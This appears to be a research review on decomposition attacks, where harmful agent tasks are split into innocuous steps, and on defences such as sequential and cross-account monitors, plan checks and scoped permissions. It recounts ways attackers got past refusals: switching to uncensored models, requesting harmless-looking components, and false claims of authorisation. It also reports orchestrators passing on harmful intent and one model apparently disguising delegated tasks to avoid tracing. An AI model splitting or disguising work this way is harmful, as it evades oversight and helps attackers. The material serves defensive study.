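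Another model helped to write software for flooding websites with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. As the conversation went on, the evidence suggested that the operator controlled nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions. The model began to object and kept objecting, but it had already delivered working tools, so the harm window had opened. This is one of the few published cases in which an agent visibly became suspicious as the evidence built up.

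Some models refused in time. Models asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, and one declined to attack a live website without written permission. Another offered to confirm suspected flaws by reading data but would not change anything on the live system. But refusals in the same logs were inconsistent. One operator was firmly refused in one conversation and got help with password attacks in another after briefly claiming to own the site.

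Talos also describes a user it judged to be legitimate, although much of the work would look the same if an attacker did it. The user was hunting for security flaws under a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The user's instructions listed which systems were in and out of scope, and the model helped document more than 40 findings. Talos says that it often couldn't tell whether a client had really authorised the testing it saw.

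The study doesn't give total numbers of requests or refusals, so its statement that safeguards "accomplished little" when they did engage can't be turned into a rate. The sample is also skewed, because it consists of logs that attackers failed to protect, and an attacker who gave up after a refusal would have left a much shorter record. The logs do show that attackers can misuse an agent without splitting up the task, so agents have to watch for other tactics too. An agent that was very good at connecting steps but believed any claim of permission would have stopped few of the attacks that Talos describes.

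### Refused attackers and other models

When one agent refuses a task, another may still complete it. Talos followed an attacker who wanted to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model pushed back, and the attacker spent a long time trying to persuade it. The attacker then switched to an "uncensored" model, which lacked the usual safeguards and did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an application's database containing records of more than 1,300 users.

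OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how a Russian-speaking operator with several ChatGPT accounts used a different way around refusals to get help with password-stealing software. When the models refused direct requests for malicious code, the operator asked for components that OpenAI describes as "not inherently malicious", and probably assembled them elsewhere. This is close to the loophole that Glukhov and colleagues described in theory. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had provided anything that wasn't already publicly available, so the harm they added may have been small. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared technical evidence with other companies.

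OpenAI could connect these requests because the operator used only a few accounts and returned to the same code in successive conversations. It would have seen much less from a single conversation.

In its broader report from October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the groups it banned increasingly appeared to be using several AI models. This doesn't show that refusals were driving them away, since people also combine models because one is cheaper or better at a particular job. One group in the report, for example, was using ChatGPT to write instructions for video models. There is therefore little direct evidence that attackers move to another model after a refusal, and the Telegram case is the best example of it. But we would expect them to move, since models without safeguards are easy to find, and Jones and colleagues had already shown in experiments that combining models can work.

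Refusing still has some value in these cases. It slowed the Telegram attacker and left the Russian-speaking operator with components instead of a finished program. But a developer who counts every refusal as a harm prevented will overestimate how much refusals achieve.

### Later reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the method used in the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one espionage operation against roughly fifty organisations, a lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel.

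A subagent may see only a fragment of a task, but a lead agent must know a good deal about the goal to divide it. Here the lead agent was the orchestrator, or part of it, and it went ahead, so missing information is a less convincing excuse. Anthropic does not say what the operators had told the agent, which may have believed the work was authorised.

It also weakens a reassurance from the theoretical work, that an attacker has to know how the parts fit together. If an agent divides the task, the attacker mainly needs to know what result to ask for. Anthropic says that several of the attackers it investigated ran operations that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Talos is more cautious. In its logs, novices produced malicious tools with a model's help, but the tools were limited and the novices struggled to improve them. Skilled attackers achieved far more.

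Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it says they are not typical misuse. All but one involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos classes. That is weak evidence that stronger models notice more, because Anthropic surrounds Mythos with extra safeguards against cyber misuse, and attackers may have had less access to it. One campaign ran for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so records kept by account would have listed its activity under those customers' names.

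Google reported one such operation in which a suspected criminal used several agents together to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. A company that reviews suspicious sessions the next morning would have found out too late to stop it.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that posted political content while pretending to be ordinary people abroad. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for one group, but the group also used it to extract usernames, remove links and format worksheets. The other group wanted a system to watch critics online, and ChatGPT gave it general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

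OpenAI doesn't describe this as deliberate splitting, and the posts attracted little attention. But the clerical work helped the operation, and a request to format a worksheet gives an agent no reasonable grounds to refuse. To notice the harm, the agent would have needed to know about the account's other requests.

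## Can a monitor that reads the whole session recognise the pattern in time?

A monitor that reads the whole session can usually recognise that something is wrong. In a recent comparison, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of harmful sequences while wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They were much worse at timing. At best, a monitor first flagged half of the harmful sequences between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completed harm. Most of the other flags came earlier, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. A monitor that reads only one session also can't connect steps that an attacker spreads over several accounts.

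### How a sequential monitor works

A sequential monitor rereads the whole session every time it grows. Suppose the stalker from the earlier example asks for a first public fact, and the monitor estimates a 5% chance that the request serves a harmful purpose. The estimate might rise to 20% after the second request and 60% after the third, as the requests together start to look like a timetable. If the company has set a threshold of 50%, the monitor stops the session at the third request.

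The monitor reassesses the whole session with each new request instead of adding up separate scores for the requests, so an ordinary request can raise the estimate sharply because of what came before it.

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices: which part of the session it reads, at which messages it gives a score, and how it arrives at that score. If σₜ is the score at message t and θ is the threshold, the first flag comes at

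t\*(θ) = min{t : σₜ ≥ θ},

where t runs over the messages that the monitor scores. If no score reaches the threshold, t\* is infinite. Lowering θ catches more harmful sessions but also raises more false alarms.

Rereading the whole session at every message takes a lot of compute. In a session of 30 messages, a monitor that does this reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages, more than 15 times as many as a monitor that reads each message once.

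Every rereading is also another chance to raise a false alarm. If each of 30 readings had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of harmless sessions would trigger at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰). The real figure should be lower, because successive readings cover mostly the same text and the monitor tends to repeat its mistakes. The problem still appears in practice. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested monitors on reasoning errors rather than misuse, and found them slightly less accurate when judging step by step than when judging the finished record. One of the models flagged about 82% of the records that contained no error.

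### DecomposedHarm and the 93% result

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, argue that a small, cheap language model with a carefully written prompt can recognise the pattern in time. To test this, they built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 agent, image-generation and question-answering tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. Attacks using the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

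Their monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of harmful intent after each one, and halts the session when the estimate crosses a threshold. Its defence success rate was 93%, higher than that of Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, or o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%, and it remained effective when the researchers strengthened the attacks. They conclude that guarding against decomposition within a session is "surprisingly easy".

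Later work partly supports this. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors by their AUC, the chance that a random harmful sequence gets a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A sequential monitor kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on split tasks, even when it ran on a model with 2 billion parameters. Long reasoning added little, and on one model it made the monitor's output 38 to 113 times as long while slightly lowering the AUC. In a different setting, *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) found that a monitor reading the whole conversation could catch most hateful picture stories built up over several requests, with very few false alarms.

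The 93% figure gives little information about timing, however. DecomposedHarm counts a harmful sequence as caught if the flag comes at or before the step that makes the goal achievable, so a flag on the first step gets full credit. Under this rule, a monitor that stopped every session immediately would catch every attack, but it would do badly on the F1 score that the researchers also report, which accounts for false alarms.

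When Pramod and colleagues reran nine of the original prompts on Google's Gemma 4, four prompts gave the maximum score to between 10% and 31% of harmless sequences, so no threshold could bring their false-positive rate under 10%. All four included worked examples. This suggests that a prompt tuned on one model needs testing again on another. It isn't a failed replication of the 93% result, because the monitor model was different and the sequences now included tool outputs.

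### The harm window

To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues mark three points in each harmful sequence:

- E, the evidence onset, is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- O, the goal onset, is the first message in which it commits to the harmful goal itself.
- O_exec, the execution onset, is the first tool call at or after O, which carries out the goal.

The harm window is W = [E, O_exec]. The researchers set E at the point where the agent announces an action, just before the tool call, so that a flag raised then can still prevent the action.

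The paper's running example has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, and ends with the theft of a company's data. At message 14 the agent writes a harmful draft, but nobody has received it, so the window for a timely flag has not opened. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the draft, and closes at message 68, when the agent carries out the theft it committed to at message 67. It is therefore 44 messages long. A first flag at message 1 or 14 is early, one at message 25 or 67 counts, and one at message 71 is too late because the data has already been stolen. Most windows are much shorter, with a median of 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for prompt injections.

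The monitor's objective is then

maximise P(t\* ∈ W | harmful), subject to P(t\* < ∞ | harmless) ≤ 0.1.

The monitor should raise its first flag inside the window as often as possible, while raising any flag on at most 10% of harmless sequences. Recall is split into early, in-time and late flags, and only in-time flags earn credit.

### How the monitors did

The benchmark has about 6,200 recorded sequences. The split tasks, 582 harmful and 583 harmless, come from the agent part of DecomposedHarm, and the researchers added a harder version of each harmful sequence. The table shows results for five monitors running on Gemma 4, as percentages of the harmful sequences that have a window.

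| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Flagged at all | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold set beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The whole session | The combined purpose of the tasks | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The whole session | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Quotes that a first model picks from the session | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 93% | 50% | 38% |
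| Requests and tool outputs (Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt) | The chance of a harmful goal | 94% | 14% | 3% |

The best-threshold column is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the same sequences they used for testing. A company would have to fix one threshold in advance. To approximate this, the last column shows results with the threshold set on a separate sample of harmless sequences, which gave false-positive rates of 8% to 13%. Over 500 random choices of that sample, the share of first flags in the window averaged about 12 points lower than with the best threshold, while recall hardly changed.

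Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. With the threshold set beforehand, the monitor that judged the combined purpose of the tasks flagged 89% of harmful sequences too early and 1% too late. No monitor in the table flagged more than about 2% of them too late.

The monitor that read one message at a time caught a surprising 78% of the harmful sequences. If every step had looked harmless, it should have caught few more harmful sequences than harmless ones, so most of the harmful sequences must contain at least one message that looks bad by itself. This fits the labels, in which the agent's first harmful commitment typically comes eight messages before its commitment to the final goal. When a monitor also judged only the agent's latest action but could read everything before it, the share caught rose to 94%. That rise is the better measure of what the history adds. Neither figure is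 much help in predicting how a monitor would do in a case like the stalker's, in which no single message would stand out.

### Why the flags come early

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as writing a forged document or profiling a private person from public pages. Two correctly flagged steps that were already harmful but had been labelled too late. Only the remaining flag had no good reason behind it.

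Some flags came one message too early. The window starts with the agent's reply, but the monitor that judged the combined purpose often flagged the user's request just before it. When the researchers moved such flags to the agent's next message, that monitor's share in the window rose from 17% to 41%. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the results of the five monitors they tested by 14 to 27 points.

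The start of the window is also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose it for every split task. When GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the sequences, it picked the same message in 27 (67.5%). Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful in itself, which people might well dispute too, so a difference of one or two messages means little. But uncertain labels probably don't explain all the early flags, because even with four messages added to the window, the best monitor's first flag fell inside it in only 63% of harmful sequences.

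### How early is too early?

Some researchers agree that early flags deserve no credit. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that break the rules at one marked step. A filter with 847 fixed patterns caught 86% of the violations, but only 23% of its detections came within three steps after the breach, about what random timing would give. It was reacting to ordinary code and also flagged 78% of the clean runs, so crediting its early flags would have rewarded luck. A language model acting as judge caught 95% of the violations, with 89% of its detections within three steps after the breach and false alarms on about 6% of clean runs.

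Other papers treat early warning as the aim. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a measure that counts a flag only if it comes before the first hazardous step, so the same flag could get full credit under that measure and none in StepShield. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, try to predict when a conversation will turn unsafe. Their system forecast 88.3% of safety failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 12.3%. The conversations did not involve tools, so it is unclear how well the method would work for agents.

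The stalking example is a reason to give early flags some credit. The harm window may contain only the last look-up, by which time the stalker already has nearly the whole timetable. A flag one step earlier would be more useful, but it earns no credit under the strict rule. But a flag on the first look-up would rest on almost no evidence and would also stop the safety adviser.

When a monitor only suspects harm, asking the user a question is much less disruptive than ending the session. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a monitor that can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop the agent. They mark the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rules and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. In training, the monitor gets the highest reward for letting the agent continue before the first sign, asking for clarification between that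 sign and the violation, and stopping the agent at the violation or later. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) similarly train a monitor that can ask about the user's purpose or steer the answer towards something safer.

StepSafe counts an intervention as timely if it comes at the last preventable step or one step before. By this more forgiving standard, the smaller version of the monitor was on time in 59% of unsafe runs, early in about 20% and too late or silent in 21%. It also interrupted 20% of safe runs across its benchmarks, twice the limit that Pramod and colleagues set.

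Comparing safe and unsafe runs of the same task better shows whether the monitor recognises the difference or just reacts to the topic. StepSafe judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of 327 such pairs. The model it was trained from did so in only 36.4%, mainly because it flagged both runs in 55% of the pairs. Training can evidently make this error less frequent. But like the twins in SEAM, these runs differ in something the monitor can read.

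### Judging the action or the conversation

A monitor can judge what the conversation is about or what the agent is doing. On split tasks, the choice hardly affects how well the monitor separates harmful sequences from harmless ones. When Pramod and colleagues had their sequential monitor judge the agent's latest action instead of the combined purpose of the tasks, its AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.952, but its flags were better timed, as the table shows.

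On prompt injections, the monitor that judged the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, while the one that judged the action had an AUC of 0.985. Every sequence in that part of the benchmark contains a malicious instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that judges the conversation therefore reads the same alarming instruction in harmful and harmless sequences, which differ only in the agent's response.

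A monitor that judges the agent's action still needs the session history. Judging the action also does not help it distinguish a harmful session from a benign one in which the agent takes exactly the same actions.

### Sequences the agent was about to refuse

If the agent refuses, the harm doesn't happen. To find out whether monitors take this into account, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful sequences up to a chosen point and replaced the agent's next step with a refusal. They made three versions of each sequence, with the refusal at the first harmful commitment, at the commitment to the final goal, or somewhere between the two. When the refusal comes at the first harmful commitment, the agent has done nothing harmful, so the researchers count any flag as a false positive.

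Monitors that judged the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these sequences on most models, far above the 10% limit. This is another case of the early-flag problem, because the monitors flagged earlier messages, before the agent had committed to anything harmful, and almost never flagged the refusal itself.

The sequential monitor that judged the conversation did much worse, flagging 82% to 99% of the refused sequences on nine models. It typically scored the refusal message between 8 and 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion. When an agent declines a task because it looks like fraud, a monitor checking for fraud can treat the refusal as confirmation.

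Calling all these flags false is debatable. The user did ask for something harmful, and a company might reasonably want to know about it, especially if the same account tries again. But a flag at this point prevents nothing, and it takes time that reviewers could spend on attacks the agent is carrying out.

### Synthetic sequences and fixed attacks

One model, Gemma 4, wrote every agent message and refusal in the split tasks and invented the tool outputs. The researchers also showed it the harmful goal, which could have left clues for the monitors. To check, they regenerated 50 harmful sequences without showing it the goal. The sequential monitor flagged 40 of the new versions, compared with 42 of the originals, so clues from the goal seem to matter little, though other clues may remain.

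Results on synthetic sessions don't always carry over to human-written ones. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on whole conversations. Both were nearly perfect on synthetic sessions. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard still had an AUC of 0.997, but Llama Guard 3 dropped to 0.695. They also found that in an existing dataset, every harmful conversation had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a program that only counted turns would have got a perfect score.

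An attacker who adapts to the monitor is a harder test. The main results from Pramod and colleagues use fixed recordings, so no attacker could change tactics after being flagged. They point to SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 test in which a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten tries at each, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In that test, the agent was the adversary and could choose its own actions. A user who splits a task has less control over what the agent does, so the monitor might do better, but we can't tell how much better from fixed recordings.

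## What can be done when the steps are spread over sessions, accounts or agents?

When an agent sees only one part of a job, somebody else has to connect the parts. The orchestrator has access to the goal. The deployer, the organisation that runs agents in its offices or in a product, knows its own rules and can pool its agents' records. The provider, the company that serves the model, can compare many accounts. Researchers have published early defences for all three. One caught about two thirds of simulated attack campaigns while refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations. Most of these defences involve reading more of what people do, and none covers steps sent to another company or to a model on somebody's own machine.

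### What an agent loses when it receives only a part

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 computer tasks with innocent instructions. The danger came from something the agent encountered, such as a phishing site, or from the result, such as confidential passwords going to an outsider. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of the tasks. When GPT-5 acted as orchestrator and gave Sonnet the steps, the figure rose to 92.7%.

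The researchers then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but had gone along with under the orchestrator. When Sonnet was given the original request again in a fresh run, it caused harm in 27.9% of them. When it was given the orchestrator's complete list of steps instead, it caused harm in 79.1%. The researchers also asked Sonnet to infer the user's aim from the list and the opening screen. When they gave it that inferred aim as its instruction, it caused harm in 86.1%.

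Sonnet had every step, so missing steps can't explain the result. The list left out something that was in the original request, so collecting all the steps doesn't always recover their purpose. The gap on these 43 tasks overstates the usual effect because the researchers chose tasks that had already shown it. The rise from 73.0% to 92.7% on the full set is a better estimate.

The orchestrator, which still had the request, made almost all of the combined system's refusals. GPT-5 also refused more often when it could delegate larger parts. Of 80 tasks, it refused 5 when it had to hand out the work in very small parts and 15 when it could pass on each job whole. The researchers think that describing a larger part forces the orchestrator to spell out the risky plan. A deployer could therefore let its orchestrators delegate in larger parts, although even then GPT-5 refused fewer than one task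 in five.

### Linking accounts as requests arrive

An orchestrator that belongs to an attacker won't refuse anything, so the provider has to look for the pattern itself, and it needs more than a monitor that reads one session at a time. Brown and colleagues, in their 2026 work on misuse spread over many accounts, built a stateful monitor that compares each new request with earlier ones from other users. It works in four stages:

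1. An ordinary monitor reads the new request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system uses these numbers to put the request into a group with related ones.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
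4. Once enough evidence builds up, a second model reads the new request together with the most suspicious conversations in its group, and allows or refuses the request.

If eₜ is the list of numbers for the new request and cⱼ is the centre of group j, the system picks the group

j\* = argmaxⱼ ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩,

which is the one with the most similar centre. If even that similarity is below a set limit, the request starts a new group. Comparing a request with a modest number of group centres is much quicker than comparing it with every past conversation.

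The second model reviews a new request if it is quite suspicious by itself, though not enough to refuse outright, or if the group has accumulated several moderately suspicious conversations. The system checks for the latter by adding up the group's k highest scores. Suppose k is 4, a review requires a total of 1.5, and an ordinary monitor refuses at 0.8. Four accounts that each score 0.4 would all get past the ordinary monitor, but their total of 1.6 would trigger a review. Reviews are rare, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

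The researchers tested the monitor by hiding simulated attack campaigns among public recordings of coding agents and web chats. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
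| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better at both levels. The researchers report that its advantage shrinks when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large, but the table doesn't show this clearly because the false-positive rates differ between the two levels.

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one and a looser setting, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns while refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. The stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier, though attackers could still do a lot of damage first. On a measure of the slowest detections, they completed 25.4 harmful steps before it stopped them, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of this improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, because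 a missed campaign counts at its full length.

Real traffic is probably much harder to screen. At a false refusal rate of 1.47%, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse about 14,700 of them, and harmful conversations are likely to be far rarer than one in a hundred. The test also covered only computer security, and it treated every attempt at a hacking exercise as forbidden. The researchers don't recommend this as a policy, but it gave them a clear line between harmful and harmless work.

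The design relies on the fragments of an attack resembling each other and at least some of them looking slightly suspicious. If a stalker spread look-ups about one person over several accounts, the shared name might well cause the monitor to group them. But if each look-up scored close to zero, their total would never trigger a review. Brown and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem, and that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide the evidence.

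### Checking the plan before handing out the steps

Inside an organisation, the orchestrator is often one of the deployer's own agents, so the deployer can read its plan. The plan may break the organisation's rules even if every step passes a safety check. For example, a company may let staff use individual facts from personnel files but require approval before anyone combines them into employee profiles.

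Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, propose checking the whole plan before any agent starts work. They wrote 14 scenarios from finance, security and human resources, and an orchestrator turned each request into a three-step plan. Two safety classifiers screened the 42 steps and passed them all. A separate language model then checked each complete plan against the organisation's policy and had to cite the clause the plan would break. It judged 10 plans unsafe and was uncertain about 4. It also read 8 harmless plans and flagged none.

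The paper reports that the full defence, which adds fixed rules about where data may flow, detected all 10 confirmed attacks. This result is circular, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the checking model had judged it unsafe. The fairer result for the model is 10 out of 14. The fixed rules were not used to define the attacks, and alone they flagged 12 of the 14 plans and none of the harmless ones. But the four rules closely match the four kinds of violation in the scenarios, so they might do worse on plans that break policy in other ways.

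Eight harmless plans are also too few to establish a false-positive rate. A checker that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless plans would have about a 6% chance of passing all eight. The researchers deliberately kept the requests for these plans within permitted limits, which may have made them easier to recognise as harmless than borderline requests from real staff.

Ahad and colleagues argue that no improvement to single-step classifiers could close the gap. Their results make this doubtful, because in another test a language model found a violation in a single step of each of the 14 plans. The classifiers may have missed these violations because they were built to spot generally dangerous content, not breaches of the company's rules. Knowing the plan without the rules wasn't enough either, since the orchestrator flagged none of its own plans when the researchers asked about them without giving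 it any outside context.

This suggests that the employer should run the check, since it has both the plan and the policy. Ahad and colleagues had a dishonest insider in mind, but the check doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it could also stop an honest employee whose request would lead to an unapproved disclosure.

An early check is less useful if the plan changes during the work. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), for example, describes orchestrators that send out workers, read their reports and assign follow-up work while other assignments are still running. A deployer using such a system would need to check the follow-up work too. Ahad and colleagues simulated their agents with prompted models, so nobody has yet shown how well the check works on a live system.

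### Sending the purpose along with the part

A deployer can also give each agent more of the information that is lost when a task is delegated. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the orchestrator summarises the user's task, a subagent receives only part of the summary, and the subagent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

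*HTN-Orchestrate* keeps more of the context. Each lower-level orchestrator receives the original task, its own objective, descriptions of the larger parts of the task that this objective belongs to, and summaries of the earlier results it needs. The system does this to coordinate work, but Ding and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect a safety benefit too, since Sonnet caused much less harm when it had the original request. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can send a false purpose, so this mainly helps when the orchestrator passes on the true one.

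Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, attaches permissions and a record of past actions to the work, and leaves enforcement to software outside the model. Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions that nobody may combine in one session. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role allows S₂, the second agent gets

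S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

When one agent delegates to another, software can limit the second agent to what both agents' scopes allow and hold it to every prohibition on either. For example, if an orchestrator may use client records and a calendar, and a booking agent's role covers the calendar and email, the booking agent gets only the calendar. If a rule forbids reading confidential files and emailing outsiders in the same session, the software blocks whichever comes second, even if different agents attempt them. The user also declares a purpose at the start, and the software checks each action against it.

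This system blocked all 544 simulated attempts to steal data. But when Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded, so the protection depends on someone identifying every dangerous combination in advance. The system also lowered agents' success rate on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

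These benchmarks mostly contain injected instructions, where the user is honest and the declared purpose can be trusted. A user planning a decomposition attack could declare a false purpose. The system also judges the type of each action, not its content, so it would probably let the stalker run the same kind of search repeatedly. Its memory ends with the session, so an attack split over two sessions gets through, as Muruaga confirms.

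*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a fresh authorisation check for every privileged action when agents from different organisations work together. An agent shouldn't accept another agent's message as proof that somebody approved the work. That would help with the unproven claims of permission that Talos found in attackers' logs, if the agent can check them independently. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds broad agreement on narrowing permissions and keeping a record at each hand-off, but warns that this agreement comes from a small number of early proposals.

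### The privacy cost of linking conversations

A provider that links conversations across accounts is watching its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The stateful monitor described above shows how intrusive this can be. Its second model reads several customers' conversations together and may refuse one person's request partly because of what strangers wrote. A safety adviser, for example, could end up in the same group as several stalkers. The person refused cannot see that evidence and would find it hard to contest the decision.

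*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by Anthropic to learn from many conversations without having people read them. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group that contains too few conversations or accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, again leaving out private details, and a final check removes any description that still contains them. Analysts see the descriptions that pass.

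In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the right categories with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated misuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, it found and banned a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, a price that will hardly stop a company from examining all its traffic, so users have to rely on the company's privacy rules.

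Clio does not mathematically guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues explain that methods such as differential privacy are hard to apply to detailed written descriptions, so they used several imperfect layers of privacy protection and tested the result. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

The privacy rules also limit what Clio can detect. Discarding small groups of conversations protects people with unusual concerns, but it can also hide a small campaign. *CLIOPATRA* gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of what Clio would remove, and a stalker might need far fewer. If analysts do find a suspicious group, somebody has to trace it to particular accounts before the company can ban them. The people in that group then lose much of the anonymity that the summaries gave them.

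Anthropic already monitors for harm beyond single prompts and individual accounts, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). For computer use and possible cyber misuse, a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of harm across an account. Investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity and compare what they find with outside reports of attacks. The company can respond by adding instructions that steer the model, stopping a reply, warning the user or closing the account.

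The statement gives no figures for how many harmful campaigns these methods catch or how many innocent users they affect. OpenAI's threat reports show that its investigators also connect accounts belonging to one operator, but the reports cover selected successes. Without recall and false-positive rates from real traffic, outsiders can't judge whether the loss of privacy makes people much safer.

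### Who should answer for which part

In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research, where it means the range of instructions that people carry out without question once they accept someone's authority. In a long chain of agents, each one may pass along a harmful task because nothing in its own part breaks a rule. They argue that agents should be able to recognise when a permitted request is unclear enough to question.

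It also proposes that an agent should be responsible for all of any task it accepts, including the parts it delegates. At set points in the chain of delegation, which the paper calls "liability firebreaks", an agent would have to either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for new authority. A permanent record would show who delegated what. These proposals are untested, and an agent has no money to pay damages, so in practice a person or company would have to be liable.

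There is some evidence that telling an orchestrator it is responsible changes what it does. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 openly harmful tasks to six models. Each model worked first alone and then as an orchestrator that could delegate to a second copy of itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the tasks alone and 77.6% as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% alone to 4.1% as a pair.

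Delegation accounted for only part of DeepSeek's increase. The orchestrator was also under pressure to finish, for example because of a deadline, while the model working alone was not. Without that pressure, the pair's figure fell to 46.9%, still well above 30.6%.

When Ying and colleagues warned the DeepSeek orchestrator that they would trace its subagent's actions back to it, the share of tasks it passed on with the harmful intent intact fell from 65.3% to 6.1%. After the same warning, GPT-5's rate of full execution rose from 36.7% to 53.1%. The researchers think GPT-5 responded by making its delegated tasks look cleaner. But they count any delegated instruction the subagent completes as full execution, even if the orchestrator has removed the harmful part, so some of the extra work may have been harmless. Adding a safety instruction to the subagent helped less, lowering DeepSeek's full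 execution from 77.6% to 67.3% and making almost no difference to GPT-5's.

A sensible division gives each party the duties that its information allows it to carry out.

| Party | What it can know | What it can reasonably answer for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent with one step | The step and what its tools show | Harm visible in its own work, and questions it should have raised |
| An orchestrator that is an agent | The stated goal and all the steps | Accepting a harmful goal, or hiding the purpose from its subagents |
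| The deployer | Its policies, its users and its agents' records | Checking plans, limiting permissions and keeping records |
| The provider | Requests from all the accounts it serves | Linking suspicious accounts and acting on what it finds |

If a business builds a product on a provider's model, the provider may see one large customer where the business sees thousands of separate users. The business can then connect one user's sessions more easily than the provider can, but the provider is better placed to notice when the same campaign uses several businesses' products.

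### What stays out of sight

Some providers can't link even the conversations on their own systems. The published Clio study left out business customers and customers with "zero retention" arrangements. If a provider agrees not to keep a customer's conversations, it can't compare a new request with earlier ones, and only the deployer can link them.

Providers could pool their records to connect steps that went to different companies, but this would let competitors' staff or models read users' conversations without their consent. Sharing evidence about known attackers is less intrusive, and Anthropic and OpenAI both do some of this. However, it helps only after one company has recognised the attack.

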